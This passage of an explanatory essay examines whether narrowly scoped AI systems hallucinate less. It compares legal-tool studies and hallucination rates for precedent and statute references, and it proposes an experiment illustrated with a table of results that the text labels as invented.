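A narrow task helps reduce hallucinations mainly because it makes the right source easier to supply. The claim that task-focused systems hallucinate less is therefore strongest when the system reliably receives the right source and can copy the answer from it. The claim is much weaker when the system has to choose among similar sources, interpret rules with exceptions or handle a failed search.

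### How much the subject matters

The legal tools' errors suggest that a specialist system with search can still be unreliable. Search may still help, since the tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without search on the same questions. That comparison is imperfect because Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to answer when it should have declined.

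People sometimes compare the tools' rates of 17–33% with the 58–82% that an earlier study found for general-purpose models. That study used different questions, so the gap may overstate the benefit of legal databases.

The tools performed poorly partly because the questions were hard. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' set, and about a third of the claims made by much newer models failed, even with web search. Fan and colleagues' standard was stricter in some ways, but the result suggests that poor design wasn't the only cause of the 2024 tools' errors.

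Error rates within law also vary with the kind of fact. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. A statute has one official text with numbered articles, while using a precedent requires identifying the right case and the right point within it. This probably helps explain why GPT-5 did so well on the GDPR, although Das and colleagues also supplied passages from the law and based their questions on it.

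Studies of different subjects usually also differ in their questions, sources or definition of an error, so these results can't show how much of the gap between open-ended and task-focused systems comes from the subject.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would use the same model and questions about pairs of similar books, such as two of Orwell's novels. The model would act as an open-ended chatbot in half of the conversations and as an assistant limited to questions about one named book in the other half. Each version would answer under three conditions: with no source, with a summary of the right book, and with a summary of the similar book. Researchers would keep the replies to a similar length and count false claims, conflations and refusals in the same way throughout.

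The table shows invented results for the share of replies that name the wrong character.

| | No source | Right summary | Summary of the similar book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chatbot | 8% | 1% | 20% |
| Assistant for one book | 6% | 1% | 17% |

With these figures, giving the chatbot the right summary would reduce its error rate by seven percentage points, while narrowing the job without adding a source would reduce it by only two. The assistant with the right summary would also have an error rate seven points lower than the chatbot without a source, but the narrower job would not explain that difference, because the chatbot does just as well with the same summary.
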